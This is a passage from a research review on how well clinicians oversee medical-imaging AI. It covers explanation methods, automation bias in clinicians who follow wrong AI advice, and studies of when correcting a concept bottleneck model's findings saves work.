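Most of the evidence on clinicians comes from other kinds of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems that read medical images. In 37 of them, the explanations showed which parts of the input had influenced the answer, often as a coloured heatmap. Only six studies used explanations based on clinical concepts, and only two used a concept bottleneck.

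The table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly and found a clear improvement.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Protection against wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 |

Explanations look much more successful on the first four outcomes than on the last, which is closest to oversight. The count includes no patient outcomes and gives a small survey the same weight as a careful experiment. The median study involved ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias.

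The better studies are less encouraging. Jin and colleagues found that 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, so the prediction accounted for nearly all the benefit. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer system. More detail made the system harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, while trust stayed about the same.

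Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood AI outputs better than they did. A hospital that asks doctors whether an explanation is clear will therefore learn little about whether the doctors can use it.

#### Evidence on clinical concepts

The results for concept-based explanations are more promising but come from few clinicians. Across six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. The explanations pointed out anatomical landmarks and problems with image quality. These ratings don't show that the clinicians made fewer mistakes.

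Two studies of prostate scans allow a rough comparison between types of explanation. In one, ten radiologists gave heatmaps poor ratings, mainly because they highlighted the wrong areas. In the other, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts, with positive results for understanding, trust and scoring accuracy. The studies also differed in design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

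Familiar clinical terms can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Gallée and colleagues gave six clinicians a model's predictions along with attribute scores and typical examples, and the clinicians became more confident whether the model was right or wrong. In a larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes, did not make them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a poorly trained concept layer can't have caused the failure.

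Both studies that found better protection against wrong advice changed what clinicians had to do with the explanation. One system presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases for the clinician to compare. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such designs work because they make clinicians weigh alternatives. A concept bottleneck could be designed to do the same by showing which findings count against its diagnosis as well as which support it.

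#### Trust as a poor target

An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations have no consistent effect on trust. Trust rose in five of the ten studies reviewed, did not clearly change in three, and rose or fell depending on the explanation in the other two. In one of the studies, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

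In another of those studies, annotations on chest X-rays improved the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine, but did not significantly improve that of radiologists. This fits Bogani and colleagues' view that people gain most when they find the task difficult. The people who gain most from the annotations may also be the least able to tell when an annotation is wrong, which is a problem for oversight.

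### When experts follow wrong advice

Automation bias is hard to measure because a doctor who agrees with a wrong answer from the AI might have made the same mistake alone. The strictest measure counts only cases where the doctor was right without the AI and wrong with it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this measure with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%.

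Half the images came with a time limit. The limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI. Human oversight may therefore give less protection in a busy clinic than a trial without time pressure suggests. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI system. The two readings of each case were at least four weeks apart, in random order. Accuracy was 91.7% with the AI and 83.2% without it, and the median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76.

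The AI showed a wrong answer in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched that answer in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of those 93 readings, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 involved a pathologist who had been right without it, so the 77.5% figure is weak evidence of severe automation bias.

Those 12 readings can look trivial or worrying:

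- They make up 0.2% of all the assisted readings. Counting every reading in which a pathologist was right alone and wrong with the AI, whatever the AI's answer, gives 32 readings, or 0.6%.
- They make up 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong.
- They make up at least 31% of the readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone, because there were at most 39 of these.

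The last figure is the most relevant to oversight, since it covers cases where a person had the knowledge to correct the AI. It is also the least certain, because the 120 readings come from only 15 cases, each with eight readers. Some pathologists may also have changed their minds between readings for reasons unrelated to the AI.

The system in this trial was not a concept bottleneck, so the trial doesn't show whether named findings would have helped. They might have helped in the 39 or fewer readings that the pathologist got right without the AI. In the other 81, the pathologist needed information that was in neither the AI's answer nor their own reading.

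Gitau warns that pathologists who leave routine cases to an AI may gradually lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. Gitau recommends interfaces that make disagreement easy and require a documented confirmation before a recommendation enters the medical record. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to test whether they lose skill in this way.

### When correcting a finding is worth the time

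Checking every finding may leave an overseer little time for anything else. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial tasks in *Measuring What Matters* to find out when corrections improve a concept bottleneck model enough to justify the effort. Because they created the data, they knew the true value of every concept and the exact rule that determined the right answer.

#### Choosing what to correct

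In the first task, models sorted pictures of robots into two invented types, based on features such as head shape and whether the robot had knees. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. The table shows a concept bottleneck's accuracy when someone corrects its uncertain concepts, starting with those most likely to change the answer.

| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All uncertain concepts |
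|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, 80% right | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, about 80% right | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

One perfect correction gave almost all of the benefit. With the more realistic expert, one correction was also better than many. Replacing the model's value with a person's helps only if the person is more reliable on that concept. If a model detects head shape correctly 95% of the time, an expert who is right 80% of the time will do more harm than good by replacing every value.

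The simulated expert and the language model were about equally accurate overall, but only the expert's corrections helped. The bottleneck model was no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, and neither was the language model, while the expert was right 80% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the language model's corrections helped and the expert's didn't. A hospital should therefore care less about a reviewer's average accuracy than about their accuracy on the findings the model gets wrong.

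Simplifying a model can also make human corrections less useful. When Skirzyński and colleagues prevented the model from using knees, it became more accurate before any corrections, because its guesses about knees no longer affected the answer. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight before. A developer who tested the model without an overseer would have removed the feature an overseer could help with most.

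#### When corrections cannot help

Corrections couldn't make up for a missing concept. In another version of the robot task, the concept list covered only the foot shapes seen in training, while 40% of the test robots had feet of other shapes. Perfect corrections raised the bottleneck's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the ordinary network's 88%.

Results were much worse when an AI model had labelled the concepts for training. Replacing all the uncertain values with the true ones cut accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, the researchers rounded the model's own concept values to "present" or "absent" without changing any of its judgements, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model's predictions had depended on information in the exact decimals (leakage), and any correction removed that information.

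Partial corrections can do harm even without much leakage, as Verghese and colleagues found with birds. Developers should therefore test a system with the corrections users are likely to make before telling them that editing will improve it.

#### Counting the cost of checking

The second task was to check completed Sudoku puzzles, which are valid if they satisfy 27 rules about rows, columns and blocks. The model had to be right about 99% of the puzzles it decided, and it passed the rest to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues measured the benefit as

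work saved = share of puzzles decided − average share of rules a person checked.

Suppose the model decides 80 of 100 puzzles alone. A person checks three of the 27 rules for each of the other 20, which lets the model decide four more. The model has decided 84% of the puzzles, and the person has checked 60 of the 2,700 rules, or about 2%. The work saved is the difference, about 82%.

The standard concept bottleneck gave almost exactly this result on clear images. With no checking, it saved 79.8% of the work. Checking up to three rules per undecided puzzle raised this to 81.9%, but checking up to all 27 lowered it to 74.5%, even though the model then decided more puzzles. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The ordinary network saved only 2.6% because its confidence was rarely high enough for it to decide a puzzle.

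Checking helped more when the images were blurred and the model made more mistakes. Work saved rose from 58.8% with no checking to 66.6% with up to three rules checked. Checking all the rules saved no more work, because the extra effort cancelled out the gain from the extra decisions.

The formula assumes that every check takes the same effort, although Skirzyński and colleagues allow for effort to vary. A radiologist might judge the edge of a nodule in seconds, while a teacher who doubts a mastery estimate may have to set the student two more problems. The formula also assumes that the model can decide some cases without a person. A clinician who has to approve every diagnosis saves time only if checking a few findings is quicker than examining the whole image, and these simulations can't show whether it is.
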